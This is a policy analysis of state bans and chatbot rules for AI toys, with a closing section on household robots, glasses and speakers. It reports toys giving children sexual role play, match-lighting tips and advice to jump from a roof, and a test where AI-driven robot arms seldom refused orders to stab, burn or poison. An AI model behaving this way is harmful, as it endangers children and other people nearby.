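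Finally, makers would have to report serious incidents, along with the number of conversations their toys had held. One report would not prove that a toy had exceeded its limit, since a popular toy could meet the standard and still fail many times a day. A sudden rise in reports after a software update would be a much clearer sign. Parents will miss most failures because small children don't report them, so makers would also need software to detect bad replies. It would have to do so without storing every conversation, perhaps by saving only flagged passages with the parents' consent.

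A large company could afford the cost, but the seller of a $10 bear might not be able to. One solution is to certify software that several toys can share, with a shorter check of each toy's personality and microphone. This would also help a regulator oversee more than a thousand makers, since many of them could use the same few certified systems.

A retailer could adopt a standard like this before any legislature does, and Amazon could use one in its new approval process for AI toys. The groups that wrote to Amazon in November wanted the toys kept off sale until independent testing showed they were safe. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that Amazon should make the process transparent and develop it with experts on children's development. Publishing the test set's design, the failure limits and each toy's results would be a good start.

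## Rules on chatbot features in any product

A feature rule forbids or requires a particular behavior of an AI system in any product. For example, a rule against chatbots telling children they love them applies to a toy bear, a phone app and a speaker. Feature rules can make bad replies illegal, which is an alternative to testing a toy before it goes on sale.

A feature rule leaves the product on sale, unlike a category ban. It usually doesn't require a company to prove anything before selling, as a capability standard does. The EU's prohibition on exploiting children's vulnerabilities is a feature rule, and American states have been adding their own. Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse).

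### What the laws forbid and require

California's SB 243 of 2025 requires fairly little. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), the operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. New York's first law on AI companions requires similar crisis referrals and reminders (WSHU, 2025).

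Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 go further. Both had passed their legislatures and were awaiting the governors' signatures when The Toy Association summarized them in March 2026. Oregon's bill restricts chatbots from simulating emotional dependence or romance and bans engagement-based rewards, which might include Miko 3's daily gems. Washington's bill requires hourly reminders that the chatbot is AI and restricts tactics such as fostering emotional attachment or encouraging isolation from family.

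The most detailed laws are California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026), and New York's S.9051-B (final text in New York State Senate, 2026).

| | SB 243 (California) | SB 1119 (California) | S.9051-B (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots | Nearly all chatbots that generate their replies |
| Forbidden with minors | Sexually explicit images, urging sexual conduct | 14 behaviors, including claims of emotion, romantic interest and excessive flattery | 12 features, including claims of emotion, personal relationships and flattery |
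| Main duties | Crisis protocol, disclosure, reminders | Risk assessment, crisis protocol, time limits, audits | Age checks before offering a forbidden feature |
| User's age | Matters only if the company knows it | Signal from the device or app store, or child protections for everyone | More than one way to check, or no forbidden features for anyone |
| Enforcement | Injured users, for $1,000 or more per violation | Public prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
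| Start | January 2026 | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 |

SB 1119 uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as California's toy ban, including the exemptions for some video-game characters and smart speakers. New York's law has no such exemptions, so it would also cover an AI wizard in a video game who tells a 12-year-old that he is afraid of dragons.

Kumma's sexual role play would violate New York's law, but its instructions for lighting a match probably would not. An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), covered replies that facilitate "substantial physical harm to others". Lawmakers removed that phrase, and the final list covers self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and alcohol but not accidents. SB 1119 doesn't list accidents either, but its risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable physical harm, and the company must take reasonable steps to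 reduce the risks identified.

### California's follow-up bills

California lawmakers considered three follow-ups to SB 243 in 2026, and only SB 1119 became law. SB 300 would have required operators to prevent sexually explicit material, rather than only take reasonable measures to prevent it. AB 2023 was the Assembly's counterpart to SB 1119. Lawmakers moved both bills to the inactive file on August 30 (GovBuddy, *SB 300*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 2023*, 2026).

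By then, neither AB 2023 nor SB 300 would have changed much. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 2023, among SB 1119's three authors, and SB 1119 deletes the clause that SB 300 would have tightened. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Even OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

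SB 1119 is partly a management-based standard, because a company must assess the risks to children before it releases or substantially changes a companion chatbot. SB 1119 also sets defaults that only a parent can change. The chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next, though this rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17, and a child may use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day.

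Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption presumably covers most AI toy makers. California's toy ban expires at the start of 2031, so a small company could resume selling AI toys there a year before it needs an audit.

The law also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a separate date for the deletion, so they should end on January 1, 2027. Their replacements don't start until July 1, so California may have weaker rules for children's chatbots during those six months than it has now.

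### One rule in a toy and in an app

New York's law forbids chatbots from simulating companionship with minors. They may not suggest that they are alive or have human emotions, imply a personal relationship, make emotional appeals or ask unprompted questions about feelings. They also may not use personal matters that the minor mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago.

Suppose a company sells a plush bear that introduces itself as a child's best friend. Under this rule, the bear can still tell stories, answer questions about dinosaurs and run a spelling game. It can't tell the child that it missed her, or ask the next morning whether she is still sad about her grandmother. Read literally, the law also forbids the bear from saying it is hungry, because that suggests it is a living fictional character. The bear can still tell a story about a hungry dragon, because the dragon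 is not the chatbot.

The bear remains legal under the feature rule but loses its main selling point. It becomes roughly a stuffed animal with a storytelling speaker, which some parents might prefer. The rule covers only the chatbot's output, so it doesn't remove other things that encourage attachment, such as the bear's big eyes or a printed card like Miko 3's.

A phone app can adapt to these rules more easily than a toy for small children, because the toy's maker has no adult version to sell instead. A company with a general-purpose chatbot can give a 15-year-old a plainer version that still helps with homework, and keep the friendlier one for adults. An app that sells AI romantic partners would have little left to offer minors, but it could keep serving adults.

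Both states' feature rules also cover products that their toy bans don't. They apply to a chatbot in a toy bear that a family already owns, and to one added by a software update after the sale. In New York, a bear bought this Christmas will have to stop acting as a friend on January 1, which could upset a child who has had a week to get attached to it.

### Checking every user's age

A rule that protects only minors requires companies to find out which users are minors. The most detailed objections to New York's approach come from *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill by The Business Council, a state business group. The memo argued that adults would have to pass an age check before using ordinary AI tools, and that companies would have to collect sensitive data about everyone.

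New York's law requires companies to delete the data immediately after the check and to offer at least one method that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. A company can skip the checks by turning off the forbidden features for everybody. But those features include opinions, flattery and memory of personal matters, which many adults want from a chatbot, so most general-purpose services will probably choose to check.

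The Business Council also saw a contradiction, because the bill defined a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, yet required age checks for all users. The final law keeps both provisions, and they can work together. A company breaks the law if it offers the features without checking ages, even if it knows nothing about its users, but it has a defense if it checks properly and misjudges one user's age. Under COPPA, by contrast, a general-audience company has less legal risk if it knows less about its users' ages.

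California relies on an age signal that a phone's operating system or app store sends when someone downloads and opens an app, so each company doesn't have to collect documents. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a developer that receives the signal legally knows the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. The signal works less well for a toy, because the toy's app is usually on a parent's phone and the signal may describe the parent. SB 1119 allows a toy maker to treat every user as a child, which is the sensible choice.

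### Vague terms and occasional failures

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI, said several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Business Council gave the example of an AI tutor that tells a student, "I think you did a great job on that answer." That could count as a personal opinion and perhaps as flattery. The council's complaint that "How can I help you today?" might be a forbidden emotional question is much less convincing.

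Vagueness is a bigger problem for rules about a chatbot's effects on users than for rules about what it says. A tester can count how often a chatbot claims to have feelings, but can't measure emotional dependence from a transcript. SB 1119 mostly lists things a chatbot might tell a child, such as that it understands the child because of a special relationship. AB 2023 would have banned "excessively sycophantic" replies and defined them partly by their effect on the user's autonomy. The final law instead refers to praise "disproportionate to the context", which still requires judgement but not evidence about the child's state of mind. New York's attorney general can write regulations to clarify the terms in that state's law.

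A clear rule can still be impossible to follow perfectly. In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the broader bill that reached him alongside SB 243, because it might have amounted to a total ban. SB 1119 revives several of AB 1064's prohibitions but requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent the prohibited behavior, so a company can comply even if that behavior occasionally occurs.

New York's law has no such allowance. It covers features that produce a forbidden reply "at any point" in a conversation. Suppose 10,000 children in the state each talk to a toy once a day, and one conversation in 1,000 contains a forbidden compliment. That would be 10 violations a day, with penalties of up to $250,000 if a court counted each one separately. An attorney general is unlikely to pursue stray compliments, but a cautious company might exclude minors altogether. The Business Council's warning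 that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools is plausible for some products. However, the final law dropped two provisions the council had attacked, one allowing private lawsuits and one banning first-person pronouns.

Industry groups raised the same concern about SB 300, arguing that a single failure could make a company liable regardless of its safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that, if so, this "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". That reply is persuasive about sexual content but much less so about flattery, and a better law would tolerate some flattery.

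### Proving what a chatbot told a child

Most violations will happen in private, often with no record that a parent can see. SB 1119 requires companies to keep, for at least three years, conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, but this won't help a parent who suspects that a toy pleaded with a child to keep playing.

Investigators can test a product by buying it and talking to it, as PIRG did, but they will mostly catch frequent behavior. They may learn of rare replies only through complaints. New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints, and California's must set up a reporting system by 2028.

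Families face a higher barrier under SB 1119, because a child can sue only after suffering actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". A parent whose only complaint is that their child has become too fond of a chatbot would probably lose, so enforcement against companionship features will depend mainly on public prosecutors.

### Why the two states also banned toys

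The same legislators worked on both toy bans and feature rules. Padilla wrote California's toy ban and SB 243, and co-wrote SB 1119. Gounardes sponsored New York's toy ban and co-sponsored S.9051-B. They evidently didn't think feature rules were enough for toys.

One likely reason is the children's age. Disclosures, break reminders and crisis hotlines may help a 15-year-old, but a toddler can't call a hotline. Feature rules also list behaviors that lawmakers already consider harmful, whereas Padilla wanted to hold the toys back until their harms were understood. SB 1119 lets parents turn a chatbot's memory back on and lift its time limits, while California's toy ban makes no exception for parental consent.

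The toy ban therefore adds a good deal to SB 1119 in California. A toy bear that complied with all of SB 1119 would still be illegal to sell if its chatbot was capable of meeting a child's social needs.

The toy ban adds less in New York. It covers a toy only if the chatbot meets several conditions, one of which is asking unprompted emotional questions, and S.9051-B already forbids those questions with minors. A maker that removed them to comply with S.9051-B would probably also take its toy outside the ban. The ban does let the attorney general act against the manufacture or sale of a toy before any child has used it, but it expires in 2032, while S.9051-B has no end date.

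## The case for a temporary ban and the objections to it

Supporters of the California and New York toy bans rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI toys may do children serious harm that is hard to reverse.
2. No adequate safety standard for these toys exists yet.
3. Children lose little by waiting a few years for them.
4. Lawmakers and experts will use the pause to write a standard.

Supporters stress different parts of the case for the ban. In letters reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California pediatricians wrote that children should not be "the testing ground for unregulated AI companionship products", and that the bill did not restrict ordinary interactive toys. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argued that research and guardrails had not kept pace with the toys and that a pause would give experts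 time to develop standards. CALPIRG, PIRG's California branch, called the toys an experiment on children's social development. Senator Steve Padilla promised to use the pause for "building a robust regulatory framework", according to a press release from his office.

### How serious the harm may be

Some bad replies could lead to irreversible harm. In the New York State Senate release on the toy ban, Senator Gounardes's office describes a tester who told a Miko robot about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested "a tree, a bench, your roof, or a window" and reminded the tester to be safe. A fall from a roof can kill, though nobody has reported a child acting on such advice.

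Padilla's fact sheet on the bill also argues that one flaw could reach millions of children at once because many toys share the same software, and that an update can change a toy's behavior after the sale. But a company can use an update to repair every toy at once, which it could not do with lawn darts.

The evidence against the whole category is weaker than supporters sometimes suggest. CALPIRG wrote to senators that all three toys PIRG tested would tell a child where to find dangerous objects, "including knives and matches". But in PIRG's results, only Kumma said where to find knives, which suggests that dangerous content is a fault of particular toys.

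Emotional dependence could be a problem with all AI toys. Hinduja (2026), who studies how young people use technology, doubts this in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*. He points out that children have always told their secrets to teddy bears and grieved when they lost the bears. Developmental researchers regard such attachments as healthy. He thinks AI toys differ in that they answer the child, and that a standard can govern what they say.

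He is right that attachment alone is not a harm. But the maker of a talking bear may be selling a subscription, and so may keep earning money from a child's attachment in a way the maker of an ordinary bear doesn't. Nobody has a test for when attachment to a talking toy becomes harmful, so a standard can't yet govern harmful attachment.

The risk also depends on age. Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* describes an experiment that asked preschoolers simple questions about real animals and made-up creatures. Four-year-olds did not consistently tell them apart, while six-year-olds answered much more like adults. If the main danger is that a child believes the bear is alive, the result supports a ban for the youngest children but not New York's limit of 12, let alone California's limit of 15. However, knowing that a companion is artificial may not prevent dependence on it. Sewell Setzer was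 14 and presumably knew that his chatbot was not really a character from *Game of Thrones*.

### Public testing instead of a ban

Hinduja's main example is Kumma, which FoloToy fixed within weeks of PIRG's report. He argues that public testing revealed the problem and public attention forced FoloToy to fix it. He also argues that a company that responds so quickly to criticism would probably obey enforceable rules.

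But Kumma is only one toy, and the Alilo bunny failed PIRG's tests again a year after similar publicity. PIRG tests only a few toys a year, so most companies can expect that nobody will test theirs. Hinduja cites PIRG's testing as evidence that a ban is unnecessary, but PIRG's California branch supported the ban.

*From bans to recalls* (2026), a Brookings policy brief on AI companions, explains why publicity may not be enough. A company that voluntarily makes a safer, less addictive product loses users to competitors that don't, so only a rule that binds every company can remove the disadvantage. This argument applies better to emotional dependence than to sexual content. A toy maker may profit from a bear that makes children reluctant to stop playing, but it gains little from one that discusses bondage, and bad publicity gives it a strong reason to fix that problem.

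These replies support binding rules, but not necessarily a ban. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* recommends regulating what data a toy collects, how it responds when a child expresses emotion or confusion, and whether it adds to the child's human relationships. The law does lack an adequate standard today, but a regulator could write one for dangerous content fairly soon.

### Careful and careless makers

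A ban treats every maker alike, however safe its toys are. Hinduja imagines one toy that records conversations, shows parents the transcripts, deletes them after 90 days and has working parental controls, and another that does none of this. California bans both toys. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that opposed the bill, told legislators that the ban removes any incentive to compete on safety, because no level of safety makes a toy legal to sell.

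The best argument for banning toys from careful and careless makers alike is that nobody can yet certify which makers are careful. Transcripts help a parent notice a bad reply, but only after the child has heard it. Still, a ban is a crude response to missing information, and it becomes harder to defend once a laboratory can tell the two kinds of toy apart.

The objection about incentives is only partly right. About a sixth of Americans live in California and New York, so companies still have customers to compete for in the rest of the country. A company that hopes to return to California in 2031 also has a reason to prepare, but it would need to know roughly what the state will require, which nobody has specified.

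Reason also warned that foreign companies would continue developing AI toys while California's developers were restricted. The sales ban applies equally to imported and California-made toys. The manufacturing ban does put California at a disadvantage, because factories there can't make the toys even for customers in other states. That probably affects few companies, since most AI toy makers are abroad.

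For an industry group, the Toy Association has shown little open opposition to the bans. Its updates *AI in Toys*, in March, and *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026), in June, described both bills without saying whether the group opposed them. It is not among the registered opponents of California's bill. The June update says the group was working with an industry coalition in negotiations over the broader chatbot bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. In a statement on connected toys, reaffirmed in October 2025, the group also promised to educate its members about keeping children safe. These actions and its work on voluntary guidelines suggest that it prefers rules it can help shape, but they are not clear evidence that the industry accepts the bans.

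### What children lose by waiting

When Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025, he wrote that "it is imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems". He thought that keeping them away from the tools altogether would not prepare them for a future full of AI. This argument is good for a 15-year-old who uses a chatbot for homework, but weak for a four-year-old, who can learn to use AI later and has plenty of other toys.

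However, a child who is 4 when California's ban starts will be 8 when it ends. If a talking robot could help that child with a language difficulty during those years, the effects of missing that help might also be hard to reverse. California could reduce this risk by exempting products for supervised use by teachers and therapists, much as EU toy law excludes products for supervised use in schools.

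### Phone chatbots as substitutes

Substitution occurs when users or sellers move from a restricted product to an unrestricted one that does much the same thing. Hinduja argues that a child without an AI bear may still have a phone or tablet with chatbot apps that have fewer safeguards. In a national study he and Justin Patchin published in 2026, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot. Nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation or encouragement toward self-harm.

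Those figures come from teenagers, but most AI toys are for younger children. A five-year-old who can't have a talking bear may play with an ordinary one, which would be a good result for the ban. But a parent who wanted the talking bear might let the child talk to a general chatbot on the parent's phone. That could be worse, because models give better replies to children when they are given the listener's age, which a toy maker can provide and a parent's account may not.

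Both states' rules on chatbot features also apply to phone apps. They make substitution less dangerous, though they won't work well for a child who uses an adult's account.

Nobody has measured how many children switch to alternatives when a product is banned, or which alternatives they choose. Researchers could find out with an inexpensive survey of families in California before and after the ban starts, but they would need to begin this month to get a proper baseline.

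### Research during a ban

Hinduja's most important objection is that a ban on sales would prevent the research it is supposed to allow time for. He argues that an afternoon in a laboratory can't show what a year of ordinary use does to a child, so researchers need to study the toys in homes.

The bans leave more room for research than this implies. California forbids making, selling and exchanging the toys, but not buying or owning them, so a university could buy some in Arizona and lend them to families. New York also forbids anyone to "distribute" them. A researcher who handed out toys there might break the law, but the attorney general can sue only the business that operates or provides the chatbot. A laboratory that builds its own talking toy has a bigger problem, because both states ban manufacture and neither law exempts research. A court might well decide that the ban doesn't cover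 a single prototype, but a university's lawyers may not want to take that risk.

A good study also needs fewer toys than a mass market would supply. Suppose 5 percent of children without an AI toy develop a problem within a year, compared with 10 percent of those who have one. Researchers who assigned the toys at random would need about 435 children in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Random assignment would also avoid a serious weakness of studying families who bought the toys. Parents may be more likely to buy a companion for a child who is already lonely, which would make the toy look harmful even if it wasn't.

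Some research would still suffer. A study of 870 children would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one child in 100,000. Companies have less reason to pay for studies of something they can't sell, and an ethics committee may hesitate to approve a study that gives children a toy the state has banned. But families in 48 other states can still buy AI toys, so researchers can study ordinary use there and compare those children with children in California. Hinduja's objection would be much stronger against H.R. 8382, the proposed nationwide ban, which has no end date.

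### Whether anyone has to use the pause

The supporters' argument depends heavily on somebody using the pause to write a standard, but neither state's law requires this, and California's budget estimates don't provide for it. According to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the state's Department of Justice expected to need up to about $850,000 a year for a lawyer, an investigator, an information technology specialist and a legal secretary to enforce the ban and review compliance. The department said it could do this work only if the legislature funded it.

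Reason predicted that lawmakers would be no closer to a framework when the ban expired. That may be too pessimistic, since a standard could come from Congress, Europe or the industry. Padilla could also introduce a bill next year to require one.

### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show which disagreements matter most. Suppose an AI toy has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it produces 1 unit of benefit per year, and if it is harmful, it does 6 units of harm per year.

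Unregulated sale is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 a year. A ban is worth 0, so it is better than unregulated sale even though the toy is probably safe. A standard that costs 0.1 and averts a share *s* of the harm is worth

0.8 − 1.2 × (1 − *s*) − 0.1 = 1.2*s* − 0.5.

This is positive if *s* is above about 42 percent. A mediocre standard can therefore do better than a ban, because it keeps the benefit of the safe toys.

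Substitution lowers the share of harm a standard must avert to do better than a ban. If half the children switch to an app that is as risky as the toy, the ban is worth half of −0.4, or −0.2, and that share falls to 25 percent. If the app is twice as bad as the toy, the same amount of switching makes the ban no better than unregulated sale.

Better evidence could change the mind of anyone who accepts the model, because the chance of harm, the share of harm that a standard would avert and the amount of substitution are questions of fact. For example, with no substitution and the other numbers unchanged, unregulated sale beats a ban once the chance of harm falls below one in seven.

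The figure of 6 is different because it combines a fact about how badly the toy hurts children with a judgment about how much fun or learning would make up for it. A lawmaker who thinks the harm should count double would use 12, and then want a standard to avert at least 71 percent of the harm. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* quotes Julie Scelfo of Mothers Against Media Addiction, who said that waiting for more families to suffer would be "a huge mistake". Someone with that view may agree with Hinduja about every fact and still support the ban, because mistakenly allowing a harmful toy seems much worse to them than mistakenly banning a safe one.

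The 20 percent in the model can also mean two things. If one toy in five is harmful, a test that identifies the bad ones is very valuable, and treating all makers alike is wasteful. If there is a one-in-five chance that all AI toys are harmful, because companionship itself damages small children, testing individual toys will not help. The first reading better fits the risk of dangerous content, and the second better fits the risk of emotional dependence.

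The calculation can also include research. Suppose a four-year ban gives researchers time to settle whether the toy is safe, and it returns only if it is. If later sales are worth an average of 0.8 a year, the total over ten years is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. If the toy stays on sale during the same four years of research, the total is only 3.2. But if sales speed up the research so that it takes two years, the total rises to 5.6. In this model, Hinduja's objection holds if keeping the toy on sale cuts the research from four years to less than about two years and eight months. The model assumes that the harm stops when sales stop. If children carry the harm into later life, the case for waiting is stronger.

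### What an expiry date adds

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken ban lasts. If AI toys turn out to be harmless, the ban ends without anyone having to persuade legislators to repeal it. Companies can also plan around the date, and it may make undecided lawmakers more willing to vote yes. California's bill passed by 39 to 0 and 74 to 1, though it is unclear from the votes how much the date contributed.

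The danger is that no standard will be ready when the ban ends. If we use the same invented numbers and ignore substitution, the value of a four-year ban over ten years depends almost entirely on what follows it.

| After the ban's four years | Value per year afterwards | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated sale resumes | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Lawmakers renew the ban | 0 | 0 |
| Sale under a standard that averts 70% of the harm | 0.34 | About 2 |
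| Research settles whether the toy is safe, and it returns only if it is | 0.8 | 4.8 |

The first row is somewhat too pessimistic for California and New York, because their rules on chatbot features will still apply to toys. But it shows how an expiry date favors the toy companies. If legislators do nothing, the toys return to the market. Supporters of an extension would have to pass a new bill, while opponents would only have to block it. Under a permanent ban, the toy companies would need a new law.

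In the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *New Study of AI Toys Highlights Need for Padilla’s Proposed Moratorium*, Padilla said the state should stop the toys "until they are proven safe for kids". His law instead ends on January 1, 2031, even if the toys have not been proven safe by then.

A better law would tie the end of the ban to the writing of a standard, which the ban is meant to allow time for. It could order an agency to publish a draft standard by 2029 and extend the ban once, by two years, if the agency was late. Toy companies would have a reason to help finish the standard, and a slow agency could not keep their products off the market forever. California has time to add such a clause. New York's ban ends 13 months later, so its legislators have slightly more time and will also be able to see what happens when AI toys return to Californian shops.

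## Applying bans and standards to more capable AI in hardware

The California and New York bans cover only toys. Lawmakers who also want to regulate household robots, smart glasses and speakers have to decide whether a ban or a standard would also work for those devices.

### Four products that are not toys

NEO is a humanoid home robot from 1X that weighs about 30 kilograms and costs $20,000. It does chores such as tidying and folding laundry, and uses a language model to hold conversations. 1X began taking orders in October 2025 and planned the first deliveries for 2026. When the robot cannot do a chore, the owner can let a 1X employee control it remotely, so a stranger may sometimes look through its cameras.

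Meta's Ray-Ban glasses contain a camera, microphones and speakers, and the wearer can ask Meta's AI assistant about whatever is in view. Friend, a $129 pendant sold purely as a companion, listens to its wearer throughout the day and comments by text in a phone app.

Amazon's Echo speakers originally set timers, played music and answered simple questions. Alexa+, the assistant that Amazon opened to all its American customers in February 2026, uses large language models, including some from the AI company Anthropic, and remembers what people tell it.

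| Product | State toy bans | State chatbot rules, in force or due in 2027 | Other important rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO robot | Do not apply | Probably apply | Product safety law on physical hazards |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Do not apply | Apply in New York, less clear in California | Laws on recording conversations |
| Friend pendant | Do not apply | Apply | Laws on recording conversations |
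| Echo with Alexa+ | Do not apply | Apply in New York, less clear in California | COPPA, if Amazon knows a child is speaking |

It is unclear whether California's law covers Meta's glasses, because Meta sells them as an assistant but the state's definition depends on whether a system is capable of meeting social needs. It is also unclear whether the law covers the Echo, because the exemption for smart speakers applies only to those that do not sustain a relationship, and an assistant with a good memory might sustain one.

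California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, while New York requires the consent of only one participant. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had violated COPPA by keeping children's Alexa recordings for too long.

### One device with many uses

A ban does the least harm when the product has one main use. If a talking teddy bear loses its chatbot, the family can still use it as an ordinary teddy bear, so they lose little. A ban on home robots with companion chatbots would also take away the machine that carries laundry for someone who can't manage the stairs. Smart glasses are an even harder case, because some blind people use them to get descriptions of their surroundings.

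Lawmakers could adopt a feature rule that leaves the device on sale and forbids only companion conversation with minors. The company would then have to work out who is talking. Unlike a phone, which usually belongs to one person, a smart speaker or robot answers the whole household, so the age on the account is a poor guide to the age of the person talking. The device could learn to recognize each voice, but a child's voiceprint is personal information under COPPA.

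Standards work better than bans for devices with several functions, because a laboratory can test conversation and movement separately. But some hazards appear only when functions are combined, and a device with 20 functions has 190 pairs of them. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to face-recognition software and public databases, and could look up the names and addresses of strangers they passed. Testing the camera alone would not have revealed this hazard, and the students had supplied the software themselves.

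### Abilities that arrive after the sale

Amazon offered Alexa+ on most of the Echo speakers that people already owned, so a speaker bought in 2020 to set timers can now hold an open-ended conversation. A ban on selling conversational speakers would not have covered that speaker, just as the state toy bans do not cover chatbots added through an update.

A robot can also gain abilities without any change to its body. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks that no model had completed in the test before.

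Model updates are a serious problem for certificates. Suppose a laboratory approves a home robot in September partly because it can't turn the knob on a gas stove. If a new model lets it turn the knob in November, the approval rests on a false assumption, even though the robot's hardware hasn't changed. Retesting after each model change helps only if the laboratory knows which new skills to look for.

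Even the model company may not have advertised some of a model's capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, presenting it as much better at using computers. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm the following week and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the fifth version of which was surprisingly good.

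Companies can also move a model to a new robot quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that an on-device Google DeepMind model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A laboratory that takes weeks to certify each robot would soon have a backlog.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, a software change can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard that calls for extra protection. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. The rule is less clear when a model company improves its model for every customer at once, because the company hasn't set out to modify any particular robot.

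### AI that can move objects

General-purpose language models can now control robots, though unevenly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten tasks. It practiced each task five times, kept its notes, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano and fitting parts on a conveyor. But in all the models' 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

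These weaknesses may not last. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the evaluation firm Playground, tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

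Specialized models can be more reliable at a narrow job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning what a robot sees and hears into movement. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid using the model picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took. Taken at face value, 96 percent still means one failure in 25. At that rate, a home robot that did 20 chores a day would fail at nearly one a day, and some failures at home, such as dropping a pan of hot oil, would be more dangerous than dropping a car part.

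Robot safety standards mostly address this sort of physical failure. ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, but not robot toys. It deals with hazards such as collisions, crushing and batteries. It also calls for makers to limit the harm from a robot's wrong decisions, either by making the decisions more reliable or their effects less dangerous.

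Such standards are hard to apply to humanoids because an emergency stop normally cuts the power, and humanoids fall over when they lose power. A 30-kilogram robot walking at one meter per second has 15 joules of kinetic energy. If it collapses from standing, with its center of mass about 0.8 meters above the floor, the fall releases up to about 235 joules. Stopping the robot beside a toddler could therefore be more dangerous than letting it keep walking. ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that actively keep their balance, but it is meant for industry rather than homes.

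The Machinery Regulation adds some requirements for autonomy. A machine that learns or acts autonomously may not go beyond its "defined task and movement space", a limit that suits a welding robot better than a robot meant to do whatever its owner asks. An outside body must assess machines that rely on self-evolving machine learning for their safety functions. Designers must also consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine, but this requirement does not specifically address children's attachment to machines. The regulation might not cover a home humanoid at all, because it excludes many household appliances that come under EU electrical or radio equipment law.

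The largest gap is in testing whether a robot judges well which requests to carry out. Suppose a four-year-old asks a home robot for the matches. A conversation test would check whether the robot tells the child where they are, and a machinery test would check whether its arm can reach the shelf without hitting anyone. The robot could pass both tests and still silently hand the child the matches.

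There is some evidence that current models wouldn't refuse hazardous instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which three AI systems controlled real robot arms and received instructions for five hazardous tasks. They explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model rejecting one task. A robot that doesn't refuse may still be too clumsy to carry out the instruction, but that protection will disappear as models improve.

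A standard for home robots should include some limits that the model cannot override, such as a cap on the force of the arms and a separate sensor that halts them when a child comes close. Google DeepMind's reasoning model can detect people and bring a robot to a safe stop, according to Parada's July announcement, but an independent sensor would still work when the model made a mistake. The sensor's certification would also remain valid after a model update, unlike most of what a laboratory can certify about the model.

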